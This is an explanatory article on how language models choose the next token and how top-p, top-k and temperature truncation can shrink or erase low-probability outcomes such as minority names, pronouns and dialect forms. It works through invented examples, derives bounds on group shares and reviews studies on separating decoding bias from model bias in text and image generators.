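# How cutting off low-probability words in AI text generation affects minority groups and existing bias

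## How a language model chooses its next word

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or parts of words. A separate procedure picks one token, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. A chatbot repeats these steps several hundred times to produce an answer of a few hundred words.

The procedure for picking the next token is called decoding. Engineers can change it without changing the model, and depending on the procedure, the same model can produce repetitive text, sensible text or gibberish. Since the late 2010s, many decoding methods have begun by setting the probability of the least likely tokens to zero, which is called truncation. It was a response to a real problem with the quality of machine-written text. Any harm from truncation would affect whatever the model assigns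 low probability, which may include the speech and views of smaller groups of people.

### The next-token distribution

The model first gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the next-token distribution, the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and every token has a probability above zero (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). A continuation with a high probability is typical of the language the model learned from, but it may still be false.

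Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast she had", and the model gives a probability of 40% to "toast", 25% to "eggs", 15% to "cereal", 8% to "porridge", 5% to "fruit" and 3% to "congee", a rice porridge common in East and Southeast Asia. (The figures are invented, and each word counts as one token.) Thousands of other tokens share the remaining 4%, including plausible ones like "leftovers" and implausible ones like "Belgium". The many low-probability tokens make up the tail of the distribution.

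### Taking the most likely text

The simplest rule is greedy choice, which takes the most likely token at every step. In this example, it produces "toast" every time the model runs.

Greedy choice looks only one step ahead, so it can miss the most likely text overall. Suppose token A has probability 0.5 and token B has 0.4, but the best continuation after A has probability 0.3 and the best after B has 0.9. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. Greedy choice takes A and ends with 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the path through B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step, it extends all of them by every possible token and keeps only the most probable few. The number it keeps is called the beam width. In this example, a beam width of two would find the path through B.

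Beam search works well when the input largely determines the output, as in machine translation or speech recognition. It works poorly for open-ended writing, and Aboulalaâ reports that developers of conversational systems have largely abandoned it.

### Drawing at random

The alternative is to draw the next token at random. Untruncated sampling does this using the model's unmodified probabilities, so "toast" comes up in 40% of draws, "congee" in 3%, and "Belgium" very rarely. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1, divided into one segment per token, with each segment as long as its token's probability. Because every step follows the model's probabilities, the finished text does too. No other method discussed here has that property, so untruncated sampling is the baseline for measuring what other decoding methods change.

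Temperature reshapes the distribution before the model draws a token. Each logit is divided by a number *T* before softmax is applied, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likely tokens, approaching greedy choice as *T* approaches zero, while temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. No token's probability falls to exactly zero at any temperature above zero, so a low temperature makes an unlikely word like "congee" rarer but still possible.

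Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws one of the kept tokens. Its weakness is that *k* stays fixed while the shape of the distribution changes from one word to the next. After "The capital of France is", one token holds nearly all the probability, so a *k* of 40 also keeps 39 poor candidates. After "The story begins with", hundreds of tokens may be reasonable, and the same *k* removes most of them.

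### Top-p sampling, step by step

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, which lets the number of tokens it keeps vary. The user picks a threshold *p*, such as 0.9. For every token it writes, the procedure keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and picks one token at random according to them.

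1. Sort the tokens from most to least likely.
2. Add up their probabilities from the top.
3. Cut the list as soon as the running total reaches *p*. The tokens above the cut are the nucleus, and all others get a probability of zero.
4. Rescale the nucleus by dividing each probability by the nucleus's total.
5. Draw one token from the result.

In symbols, let *V* be the vocabulary and let $P(x \mid x_{1:i-1})$ be the probability of token *x* given all the tokens before position *i*. The nucleus $V^{(p)}$ is the smallest subset of *V* for which

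$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid x_{1:i-1}) \ge p .$$

Write $p'$ for the sum on the left. A token inside the nucleus then has the rescaled probability

$$P'(x \mid x_{1:i-1}) = \frac{P(x \mid x_{1:i-1})}{p'} ,$$

and for every token outside the nucleus $P'$ is zero.

In the breakfast example with *p* = 0.9, the running total is 88% after "porridge" and passes the threshold when "fruit" brings it to 93%. So the nucleus has five tokens, $p'$ is 0.93, and each remaining token's probability is multiplied by 1/0.93, an increase of about 7.5%. The table compares this with the other methods.

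| Next token | Model's probability | Running total | Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | Top-k, *k* = 3 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 40% | 40% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| eggs | 25% | 65% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 24.5% |
| cereal | 15% | 80% | 16.1% | 18.8% | 8.8% |
| porridge | 8% | 88% | 8.6% | 0 | 2.5% |
| fruit | 5% | 93% | 5.4% | 0 | 1.0% |
| congee | 3% | 96% | 0 | 0 | 0.4% |
| all others | 4% | 100% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% |

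Top-p removes both "congee" and "Belgium" because the cutoff is based only on the size of a probability, not on why it is small. Since $p'$ is never less than *p*, no token's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/*p* in one step, which is about 1.11 at *p* = 0.9. Top-k has no such limit. If a thousand tokens were equally likely and *k* were 40, each remaining token would become 25 times as likely as before.

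Engineers often combine the settings, conventionally in the order temperature, top-k, top-p, and the order can change which tokens remain. At a temperature of 0.5, "toast", "eggs" and "cereal" together have 96% of the probability. Applying a top-p of 0.9 afterwards keeps only those three, so "porridge" and "fruit" are removed as well, although top-p alone would have kept them. Temperature removes no tokens by itself, but a low temperature can make a later truncation step remove more of them.

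### Why engineers began to truncate

In 2019, neither of the obvious methods produced acceptable prose. Holtzman and colleagues worked with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They then compared these continuations with text written by people.

The methods that seek the most likely text often fell into loops, ending a passage with the same phrase at least three times in a row. This happened in 73.66% of greedy texts and 28.94% of texts from a beam search of width 16, compared with 0.28% of human texts. In one case, beam search was given a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again. Part of the cause is that each time a phrase recurs, the model assigns a higher probability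 to repeating it again. More generally, these methods don't match how people write, since people regularly use words that are not the most predictable.

Untruncated sampling produced almost no loops (0.22%) but tended to drift into nonsense. Its continuation of a story about stranded whales included the invented word "umidauda", apparently the name of a bird. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the words in a text, was 12.38 for human text, 22.73 for untruncated samples, and about 1.5 for greedy and beam-search text.

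Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together hold too much of the probability. A calculation by Aboulalaâ shows why even a small share could do damage. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, the chance of generating 500 tokens without drawing one is 0.97 to the power of 500, or less than one in a million. Once the model draws an implausible token, it has to continue from it, and the text can go off course. The argument also assumes that the tail is mostly error, which the calculation doesn't test.

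Top-p with *p* = 0.95 brought perplexity to 13.13, close to the human figure, and kept loops at 0.36%. Top-k also came close, at 13.82, but only with *k* = 640, far above the values then in common use. With *k* = 40, perplexity was 6.88, so the text was much more predictable than human writing. Top-p had the highest HUSE, a score that combines human judgements of how typical a text seems with the model's probability for it. It scored 0.97, compared with 0.94 for top-k with *k* = 640 and 0.67 for untruncated sampling.

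Two details in these results are relevant to fairness, though the 2019 paper was not about it. First, when Holtzman and colleagues applied the HUSE score directly, both truncation methods got nearly zero, because truncation makes most tokens impossible and human text contains some of those tokens. To get usable scores, they generated the text for this test from a blend that gave 10% weight to the model's original distribution. The winning score therefore belongs to a softened version of top-p that ruled out no token completely. Second, untruncated sampling came closest to human text in how often it used common and rare words, even though it slightly overused rare ones. Truncation made the text more coherent but reduced its vocabulary. For GPT-2 that was plainly a good trade for most readers, but the experiment did not measure whose vocabulary was lost.

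### Who controls the settings in late 2026

Much of the research on decoding assumes that someone chooses a temperature and a value of *p*. For the strongest commercial models, the company now usually makes that choice. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, does not support custom values for temperature or top-p. It also does not give developers log probabilities, which would let an outsider see part of the next-token distribution. For the wider family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers, is "none". That option is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

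Anthropic also restricts these settings. Its Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than 1.0, any top-p below 0.99 and any top-k, according to the reference pages for Anthropic's programming tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can also return an error for them. An entry of November 3 in the same notes implies that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. Other services are less restrictive. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes temperature as a setting developers can change. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, uses a temperature of 1.0 when a request does not set one, according to its *Parameters* page.

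Users can't tell from a locked setting which value the company itself uses. Aboulalaâ calls top-p the default in the conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but cites no source. The few values that Anthropic still accepts suggest, if anything, little or no truncation, since a temperature of 1.0 leaves the distribution unchanged and a top-p of 0.99 or more cuts at most the last 1% of the probability. This is only an inference from what the interface allows, and the company's servers may work differently.

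Anyone can download an open-weight model, and whoever runs it chooses the sampling settings. *Sampling parameters*, a manual page for software that runs models, explains that users can set temperature, top-k and top-p by typing a command mid-session, and that the software applies them in the conventional order. A developer who builds a product on such a model can therefore truncate heavily, and the people who read the output may not know it.

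A low-probability word may be a mistake, but it may also be a correct form in a dialect, the name of a less common identity or part of an opinion that few people hold. Truncation removes all of these by the same rule and redistributes their probability among the more likely words. If this happens often enough, the model's output will be more skewed towards the majority than its original probabilities were.

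## When truncation erases a minority outcome and when it does not

Top-p sampling keeps a token if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than *p*. Whether a rare word is kept therefore depends on the probabilities of the words ranked above it as well as its own. Two invented examples show the consequences for a single word and then for a group of words.

### One sentence, three pronouns

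Suppose the text so far is "The nurse said that", and the model gives a 70% probability to "she" as the next word, 22% to "he", 6% to "they" and 2% to everything else. The table shows the probabilities after top-p sampling at three thresholds. The last column is for temperature, which is discussed below.

| Next token | Model's probability | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
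| she | 70% | 71.4% | 76.1% | 100% | 90.4% |
| he | 22% | 22.4% | 23.9% | 0 | 8.9% |
| they | 6% | 6.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| all others | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% |

At *p* = 0.95, "she" and "he" together reach only 92%, so "they" stays in the nucleus and its share rises slightly. At *p* = 0.9, "she" and "he" pass the threshold without "they", which falls to zero. Its probability is split between them, so "he" rises to 23.9% although it is also a minority option. At *p* = 0.7, "she" reaches the threshold alone, so the model writes "she" every time.

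So a minority option can gain share before it disappears as the threshold falls. Every threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.92 gives "he" the same 23.9% share, but at 0.70 its share drops to zero. Someone who tested only 0.95 and 0.9 would conclude that truncation raises the share of "he".

In real distributions, "he" can also compete with many tokens that have nothing to do with gender. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2, given this prompt, assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he", leaving nearly three quarters for other words. The pronoun may also refer to someone other than the nurse.

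A token with a probability above 1 − *p* always survives, however the remaining probability is distributed, because the tokens ranked above it can't add up to *p*. "They", at 6%, is therefore certain to survive at *p* = 0.95 but not at *p* = 0.9. A token below 1 − *p* may be cut, and the risk is greatest when another token has most of the probability. After "My name", for example, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 96%, so a *p* of 0.95 would remove "was" (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022, *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*).

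### Twenty names at 1% each

Now suppose the model is about to name a character in a story. Four names common in the majority group each have a 20% probability, and twenty names from a minority group each have 1%, so the minority names have 20% in total. Each name is one token.

At *p* = 0.9, the four common names bring the running total to 80%, and ten of the rare names bring it to 90%. The minority's share is then 10/90, or 11.1%. At *p* = 0.8, the four common names alone reach the threshold, so the minority's share is zero.

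Truncation also removes some names entirely, which their combined probability does not show. At *p* = 0.9, ten of the twenty names are cut and the other ten rise to 1.1% each. With exact ties, the choice of which ten to keep is arbitrary. In a real model the probabilities differ slightly, so the same names are cut every time the same text precedes them, and a model later trained on these stories would have no examples of those names in that context.

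The minority loses here because its probability is spread across many names, not because its total is small. If one name held the whole 20%, there would be five names at 20% each, and top-p at 0.9 would keep all five with their shares unchanged. Truncation can also favor the minority. If the minority has a single name at 20% and the majority has eighty names at 1% each, a *p* of 0.5 keeps the minority name and thirty of the majority names, which doubles the minority's share to 40%. Truncation works against thinly spread probability whichever group it belongs to, so it works against minorities to the extent that their words are individually rarer.

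The effect also depends on how the model splits words into tokens. If all twenty minority names began with the same token, that token would have a probability of 20% and would survive at *p* = 0.9. The model would then choose among twenty endings at 5% each, and truncation would keep eighteen. The minority's total probability would stay at 20%, and it would lose two names instead of ten.

### How far one step can shift a group's share

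These cases have exact limits. Let *m* be the total probability of a group of tokens, *r* the part of that probability inside the nucleus, and $p'$ the total probability of the nucleus, which is at least *p*. Truncation changes the group's share from *m* to $r/p'$.

In the best case for the group, all of it survives and the nucleus is as small as possible, so *r* = *m* and $p' = p$. The new share is then $m/p$. In the worst case, all the deleted probability comes from the group, so $r = m - (1 - p')$ and the new share is $1 - (1-m)/p'$. This is lowest when $p' = p$. A share can't be below 0 or above 1, so the new share $m'$ satisfies

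$$\max\left(0, \frac{m-(1-p)}{p}\right) \le m' \le \min\left(1, \frac{m}{p}\right).$$

| Group's share in the model | Range at *p* = 0.95 | Range at *p* = 0.9 | Range at *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 to 5.3% | 0 to 5.6% | 0 to 7.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% to 10.5% | 0 to 11.1% | 0 to 14.3% |
| 20% | 15.8% to 21.1% | 11.1% to 22.2% | 0 to 28.6% |
| 40% | 36.8% to 42.1% | 33.3% to 44.4% | 14.3% to 57.1% |

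For *p* = 0.9, the figure for the twenty names is 11.1%, which is exactly the lower limit. Top-p can erase a whole group in one step only if the group's total probability is 1 − *p* or less.

Marwitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) proved a closely related result in *Denoising the Future*. A top-p cut moves a distribution by at most 1 − *p* in total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes. Their paper is about speeding up models of systems that move between states, such as the weather, but they warn that the method amplifies biases in the underlying model and could cause problems for minorities. This can happen because a loss of five percentage points is small for a group with 60% of the probability but eliminates a group with 5%.

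Top-k gives groups no such protection. In the earlier case of a thousand equally likely tokens and a *k* of 40, a group made up of the 40 surviving tokens would go from 4% to 100% of the output. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) state in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* that top-p always retains at least *p* of the probability, while top-k is certain to retain only *k* divided by the size of the vocabulary. For their models, which had 50,432 tokens, a *k* of 50 guarantees about 0.1%. With 0.001 in place of *p*, the formula shows that a group starting with between 0.1% and 99.9% of the probability could end up with anything from 0 to 100%. Real distributions are rarely flat enough to produce such extremes, but top-k does not rule them out.

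### Temperature reduces without erasing

Top-p leaves the ratio between any two surviving tokens unchanged. In the nurse example, "she" is 3.2 times as likely as "he" both before and after a cut at *p* = 0.9. Temperature raises every ratio to the power 1/*T*, so at *T* = 0.5 the ratio of 3.2 becomes 10.1.

Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce a group's overall share more than a moderate cut does. "They" keeps 6.1% under top-p at 0.95 but only 0.7% at a temperature of 0.5. In the names example, a temperature of 0.8 lowers the minority's share from 20% to 10.6%, about the same as top-p at 0.9, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 1.2%.

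At a temperature of 0.8, all twenty minority names remain possible, at about 0.5% each, so a user who asks for enough stories will eventually see every one. With top-p at 0.9, ten of those names never appear at that point in the text, however many stories the user asks for. The two settings would look equivalent in a study of output that records only group totals.

When engineers use both temperature and top-p, the order matters, as it did for "porridge" and "fruit" in the breakfast example. At a temperature of 0.5 and a *p* of 0.95, applying temperature first, as is conventional, deletes "they", while applying top-p first keeps it at 0.7%. llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models, applies top-p first by default, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026). Two programs with identical settings can therefore differ in which words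 they can produce.

### From one word to a whole text

Generating a paragraph takes a hundred or more draws. Sampling cannot produce an exact passage if even one of its tokens falls outside the nucleus at its position.

Most human writing contains tokens that truncation would remove. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked each token of human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports against the distributions of five open models. On average, 8.0% of the tokens fell outside the nucleus at *p* = 0.9 and 3.9% at *p* = 0.95. If these misses were independent, 19% of 20-token sentences would have every token inside the nucleus at *p* = 0.9, and 45% would at *p* = 0.95. The researchers point out that the misses probably aren't independent, so these percentages are rough.

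Losing an exact wording is much less serious than losing what it expresses. Truncation eliminates a kind of text only when it blocks every way of writing it. For example, a model that can't write "they" straight after "The nurse said that" may still write "The nurse said that the shift had left them exhausted".

The mathematical guarantee, however, shrinks quickly with length. For a text *y* of *n* tokens that survives truncation, the probability under top-p is

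$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)}{p'_1 \, p'_2 \cdots p'_n},$$

where *P*(*y*) is the model's own probability for the text and $p'_i$ is the total probability of the nucleus at step *i*. Each of these totals is at least *p*, so their product is at least $p^n$. The limits for a single step then apply to whole texts with $p^n$ in place of *p*. For *p* = 0.95 and 100 tokens, $p^n$ is about 0.006. A kind of text that makes up 1% of the model's untruncated output could in principle make up all of the truncated output, and one that makes up 99% could vanish.

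That is a worst case. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) measured how quickly texts generated under two settings diverge in practice. They paired the random draws so that both settings produced the same text until a draw selected a token that only the looser setting allowed. They compared top-p at 0.98 and 0.99 on school mathematics problems, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. The texts diverged within 256 tokens in about 44% of cases. The figure would have been 93% if the tokens kept at each step had held exactly 98% and 99% of the probability. It was lower because many tokens are so predictable that both settings keep the same candidates.

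Accuracy on the problems differed by only 0.2 percentage points between the two settings. Across the eight pairs of settings with both measurements, the accuracy gap was at most 2.4% of the maximum that the divergence between the texts allowed. So truncation can change a large share of texts while barely changing the result that matters. Mathematics is close to a best case, however, because many wordings lead to the same answer, while a character's name or pronoun can depend on one draw.

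Early draws also matter more than late ones, because a language model takes its own earlier text as input for each new token. Once it has written "she", later pronouns tend to match. Marwitz and colleagues showed that in systems that gradually forget their past, the error from repeated top-p cuts stays below (1 − *p*)/γ, where γ measures how quickly the system forgets. But if a language model's state is the whole text so far, two different openings never lead to the same state, so γ is zero and the bound puts no limit on the error.

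### What step-by-step rescaling does to the texts that survive

Truncation also raises the probabilities of surviving texts by different factors. After each cut, the procedure divides the remaining token probabilities by the nucleus's total, which varies with the context. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, call this local normalisation distortion. They define it by comparing the usual step-by-step rescaling with an alternative that deletes the same tokens but rescales only once, over complete texts. The alternative preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two surviving texts, but it is far too slow for ordinary use.

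The paper's example uses top-k with *k* = 2, which keeps only the two most likely words at each step. After "The cat sat on", the model gives "a" 10% and "the" 30%, so those two words remain. Two continuations survive after "a", including "a fence", each with an overall probability of 1%. Two more survive after "the", at 18% and 6%. The four surviving texts total 26%, so rescaling the probabilities of whole texts once gives "a fence" 1/26, or 3.8%. Rescaling at each step instead gives "a" 10/40, or 25%, and then gives "fence" 50%, so "a fence" ends up at 12.5%.

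The gap arises because the two surviving tokens after "a" held only 20% of the probability, so rescaling multiplied their probabilities by 5. After "the", the surviving tokens held 80%, so rescaling multiplied their probabilities by only 1.25. In general, a surviving text's probability rises most when the cut removes a lot of probability from the contexts it passes through. This can even reverse the order of two texts. Gareev and colleagues give a small example in which one text is more likely than another under the model but less likely under top-k sampling.

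Kempton and Burrell measured the distortion with Llama 2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. They generated 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts with each method and calculated how much step-by-step rescaling had changed the relative probability of the two texts in each pair. For a fair comparison, they chose settings that required the same average amount of rescaling. The table gives the change in the median pair, converted from logarithms into factors.

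| Matched settings | Top-k | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 5, *T* = 0.91, *p* = 0.77 | about 5,600 | 74 | 11 |
| *k* = 50, *T* = 0.95, *p* = 0.88 | 27 | 11 | 2.9 |
| *k* = 150, *T* = 0.99, *p* = 0.96 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Top-p distorts least because the words it keeps always have a total probability between *p* and 1, while that total can vary widely under top-k. At the mild setting of *p* = 0.96, half of the pairs shifted by a factor of 1.3 or less. A factor of 11 at *p* = 0.77 is large, but it applies to individual texts. The experiment did not sort texts by group, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out across a group.

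The distortion from rescaling at each step does not necessarily harm minorities. Suppose the first token decides whether a story is of a majority kind (80%) or a minority kind (20%), and *p* is 0.9. Both first tokens survive with their shares unchanged. Suppose also that at each of the next twenty steps, the nucleus holds 97% of the probability in majority stories but only 90% in minority stories, which are harder for the model to predict. With step-by-step rescaling, the usual method, the minority keeps its 20% because later steps don't change the first draw. If probabilities were instead rescaled once over complete texts, its share would fall to 5.3%, because far fewer minority stories stay inside the nucleus for all twenty steps. However, the minority stories that the usual method produces contain only their more predictable wordings.

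Researchers disagree about whether the distortion is a defect. Kempton and Burrell argue that it is. In their tests on 15-token texts, rescaling once gave a better balance between variety and the model's own probability for the text, and it removed top-k's disadvantage against top-p. Gareev and colleagues approximated the same method for texts of up to 512 tokens, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most configurations, its output was less like human writing than the output of ordinary top-k and top-p. Its texts were also shorter and more repetitive. The two results are compatible, since the studies used different text lengths and different measures of quality. Rescaling once also favours short texts, because a long text has more chances to leave the nucleus. The second study is more relevant to the longer texts that people ask for, and it gives little reason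 to expect that removing the distortion would be an easy improvement.

### A small measured case

Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, measured how truncation affects a less likely outcome unrelated to social groups. They used sentence openings with two possible structures, such as "The employees understood the contract". "The contract" may be what the employees understood, or it may begin a new clause, as in "The employees understood the contract would be changed very soon". The models' completions usually fit the first reading.

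The experiment used 20 such openings and 100 completions of each per setting, from the small version of GPT-2 and from an LSTM, an older type of neural network. A program that analyses grammar then classified the completions. It matched a linguist's labels in 99% of the cases checked. The table shows how often the less likely reading appeared on average.

| Setting | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Untruncated sampling | .27 | .19 |
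| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | .24 | .18 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.75 | .23 | .15 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.6 | .22 | .15 |
| Temperature 0.9 | .24 | .18 |
| Temperature 0.75 | .24 | .15 |
| Temperature 0.6 | .23 | .14 |

For GPT-2, top-p at 0.9 cut the rate from .27 to .24, a drop of about one ninth. With roughly 2,000 completions per setting, chance could move each figure by about one percentage point, so the small differences between .24, .23 and .22 are weak evidence on their own. The overall decline is more convincing because it appears in both models and with both methods. Temperature and top-p lowered the rate by about the same amount here, although only top-p makes some completions impossible. The averages could also hide individual openings for which the less likely reading disappeared.

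Even at *p* = 0.6, GPT-2 kept about four fifths of the original rate. Truncation at a single step could have erased the reading completely, since .27 is less than 1 − 0.6. The reading probably survived because it does not depend on any one word. "Was", "would", "had" and many other continuations lead to it, and some are common enough to stay in the nucleus.

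## Telling bias from sampling apart from bias in the model

Aina and Linzen could tell how truncation affected the less likely reading because they also measured how often it appeared without truncation. Studies of social bias often lack that baseline. They count who appears in a model's output, so if women are rare, the cause may be the model's probabilities, the decoding method or both.

Model bias is a skew already present in the model's untruncated distribution. Decoding bias is the further skew that the sampling settings add to the output. A developer can remove decoding bias by changing a setting, while correcting model bias usually takes different training or prompts.

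### Holding the model fixed

A researcher can separate decoding bias from model bias by changing only the decoding method. They run the same prompts through the same model twice, once with untruncated sampling and once with, for example, top-p at 0.9, and compare each group's share in the two sets of texts. If a group's share differs by more than chance would explain, the difference is decoding bias.

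A little algebra shows why this works even when people disagree about fairness. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as an attribute's observed share minus its share in an ideal reference distribution. Let *s* be that ideal share, *m* the group's share under untruncated sampling and *m*′ its share after truncation. Then

$$m' - s = (m - s) + (m' - m).$$

The left side is the total bias of the output. On the right, the first bracket is model bias and the second is decoding bias. The ideal share *s* does not appear in the second bracket, so two people who disagree about what share of fictional nurses should be men can still agree on how far truncation moved that share, even if they disagree about whether the change was an improvement.

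The comparison needs a large sample. A group with a true share of 4% will be missing from a set of 30 outputs about 29% of the time by chance alone, which would look like erasure. Researchers also have to check each prompt separately. If truncation makes fictional nurses more often female and fictional mechanics more often male, the overall share of women may not change.

Some untruncated text is too garbled for anyone to tell who it is about. Leaving it out distorts the baseline if garbling is more common in stories about one group. Outsiders also can't run the test on models with locked settings, such as GPT-6 Astra.

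### Which share is the right one?

Measuring decoding bias only requires comparing the output with the model's own distribution. Whether the output is fair has to be judged against another standard, usually the training data, the real population or equal shares for every group.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six leading language models to create a character who is a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. The researchers list three possible baselines, which are women's share of current US chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%) and an equal split (50%). All six models exceed all three, so the choice of baseline changes the size of the skew but not its direction.

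When the model is less skewed, the choice of standard can change whether truncation appears to increase or reduce bias. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model gives female CEOs 40% of its probability, women were 36% of the CEOs in its training text, and truncation lowers their share of the output to 34%. The table shows the gap from each standard in percentage points.

| Standard | Women's share | Gap without truncation | Gap with truncation | Truncation moves the output |
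|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own distribution | 40% | 0 | −6 | further away |
| Training data | 36% | +4 | −2 | closer |
| Current US chief executives | 33.0% | +7.0 | +1.0 | closer |
| US residents | 49.8% | −9.8 | −15.8 | further away |
| Equal shares | 50% | −10 | −16 | further away |

Truncation lowers women's share by six percentage points in every row. Someone who wants fiction to mirror today's workforce would welcome that drop, though it would be objectionable to anyone who wants equal shares.

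Zheng and colleagues argue that a statistic needs to be justified before it is used as a target. For invented characters in present-day settings, they defend using the resident population. They reject occupational figures unless the aim is to reproduce a workforce, because those figures partly reflect barriers to entry and discrimination. The choice of target strongly affects the scores in their data, which cover 51,840 generated characters in 12 geographic settings. The models' average distance from the population-based targets was between 0.51 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing those targets with equal shares changed the score for an individual comparison by 0.28 to 0.36 on average. The two targets are nearly the same for gender, but for religion or sexual orientation, equal shares would make very small groups appear as often as very large ones.

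In an earlier study, *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) raised the question of whether models should reflect existing inequality or correct it. They collected 396,000 sentence completions from GPT-2 and compared the jobs it gave to men and women with US labor statistics. For most occupations GPT-2 reproduced the real gender skew, and where it deviated, it tended towards parity. They left top-k and temperature at the software's defaults to see what ordinary users would get. That choice suited their purpose, but it means the comparison reflects the combined effect of GPT-2 and its settings.

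Training data is surprisingly hard to use as a neutral standard, because its captions can differ from the prompts used to test the model. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts. Women appeared in 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in only 10% of the generated images of engineers. This comparison overstates how much the model worsened the skew, because many captions stated the person's gender while the test prompts did not. People mention gender more often when it is unusual for the occupation. For example, 68% of the training examples of female mechanics had a gender word in the caption, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among engineer captions without gender words, 10% of the images showed women, the same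 share as in the generated images.

Across all the occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to be 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than its training data. The gap fell to 4.35 points when Seshadri and colleagues compared the prompts only with similarly worded captions that had no gender words. Even a well-matched comparison with training data can't separate bias in the model from bias due to sampling, because a model may drift from its data during either training or sampling.

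A study can avoid these problems when measuring the effect of one change by using the model's own output without that change as the baseline. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of generated faces, uses two baselines for this reason. It compares the faces with world population statistics to measure the total skew, and with the same model's output for a prompt that names no emotion to measure what adding an emotion changed. For truncation, the equivalent of the second baseline is the same model's output sampled without truncation.

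### Face images with and without truncation

Early image generators produced a smaller share of minority faces than their training photographs contained. In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained several generators on photographs of US engineering professors, 24% of whom annotators saw as non-white. Annotators saw 1.33% of the faces from a generator called DCGAN as non-white, or two out of 150, and 11.33% of those from a newer one, ProGAN. The researchers attribute the drop to mode collapse, in which a generator learns to produce only some of the kinds of image in its training data. This bias is in the model, so no sampling setting can restore faces the generator never learned to make.

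Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, found a different pattern in StyleGAN2-ADA, a stronger GAN. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains one network to make images from random numbers and another to tell those images from real ones. The researchers studied a generator trained on FFHQ, a widely used set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr. They also trained three more on sets of 12,000 photographs with fixed proportions of Black and white faces. Paid annotators then recorded the perceived race of the person in each image, in samples of about 1,000.

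Without truncation, the racial mix matched the training data in all four cases. The table counts only faces that annotators labeled Black or white.

| Training set | Black share in training | Black share generated, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |
| 20% Black, 80% white | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| 50% Black, 50% white | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| 80% Black, 20% white | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |

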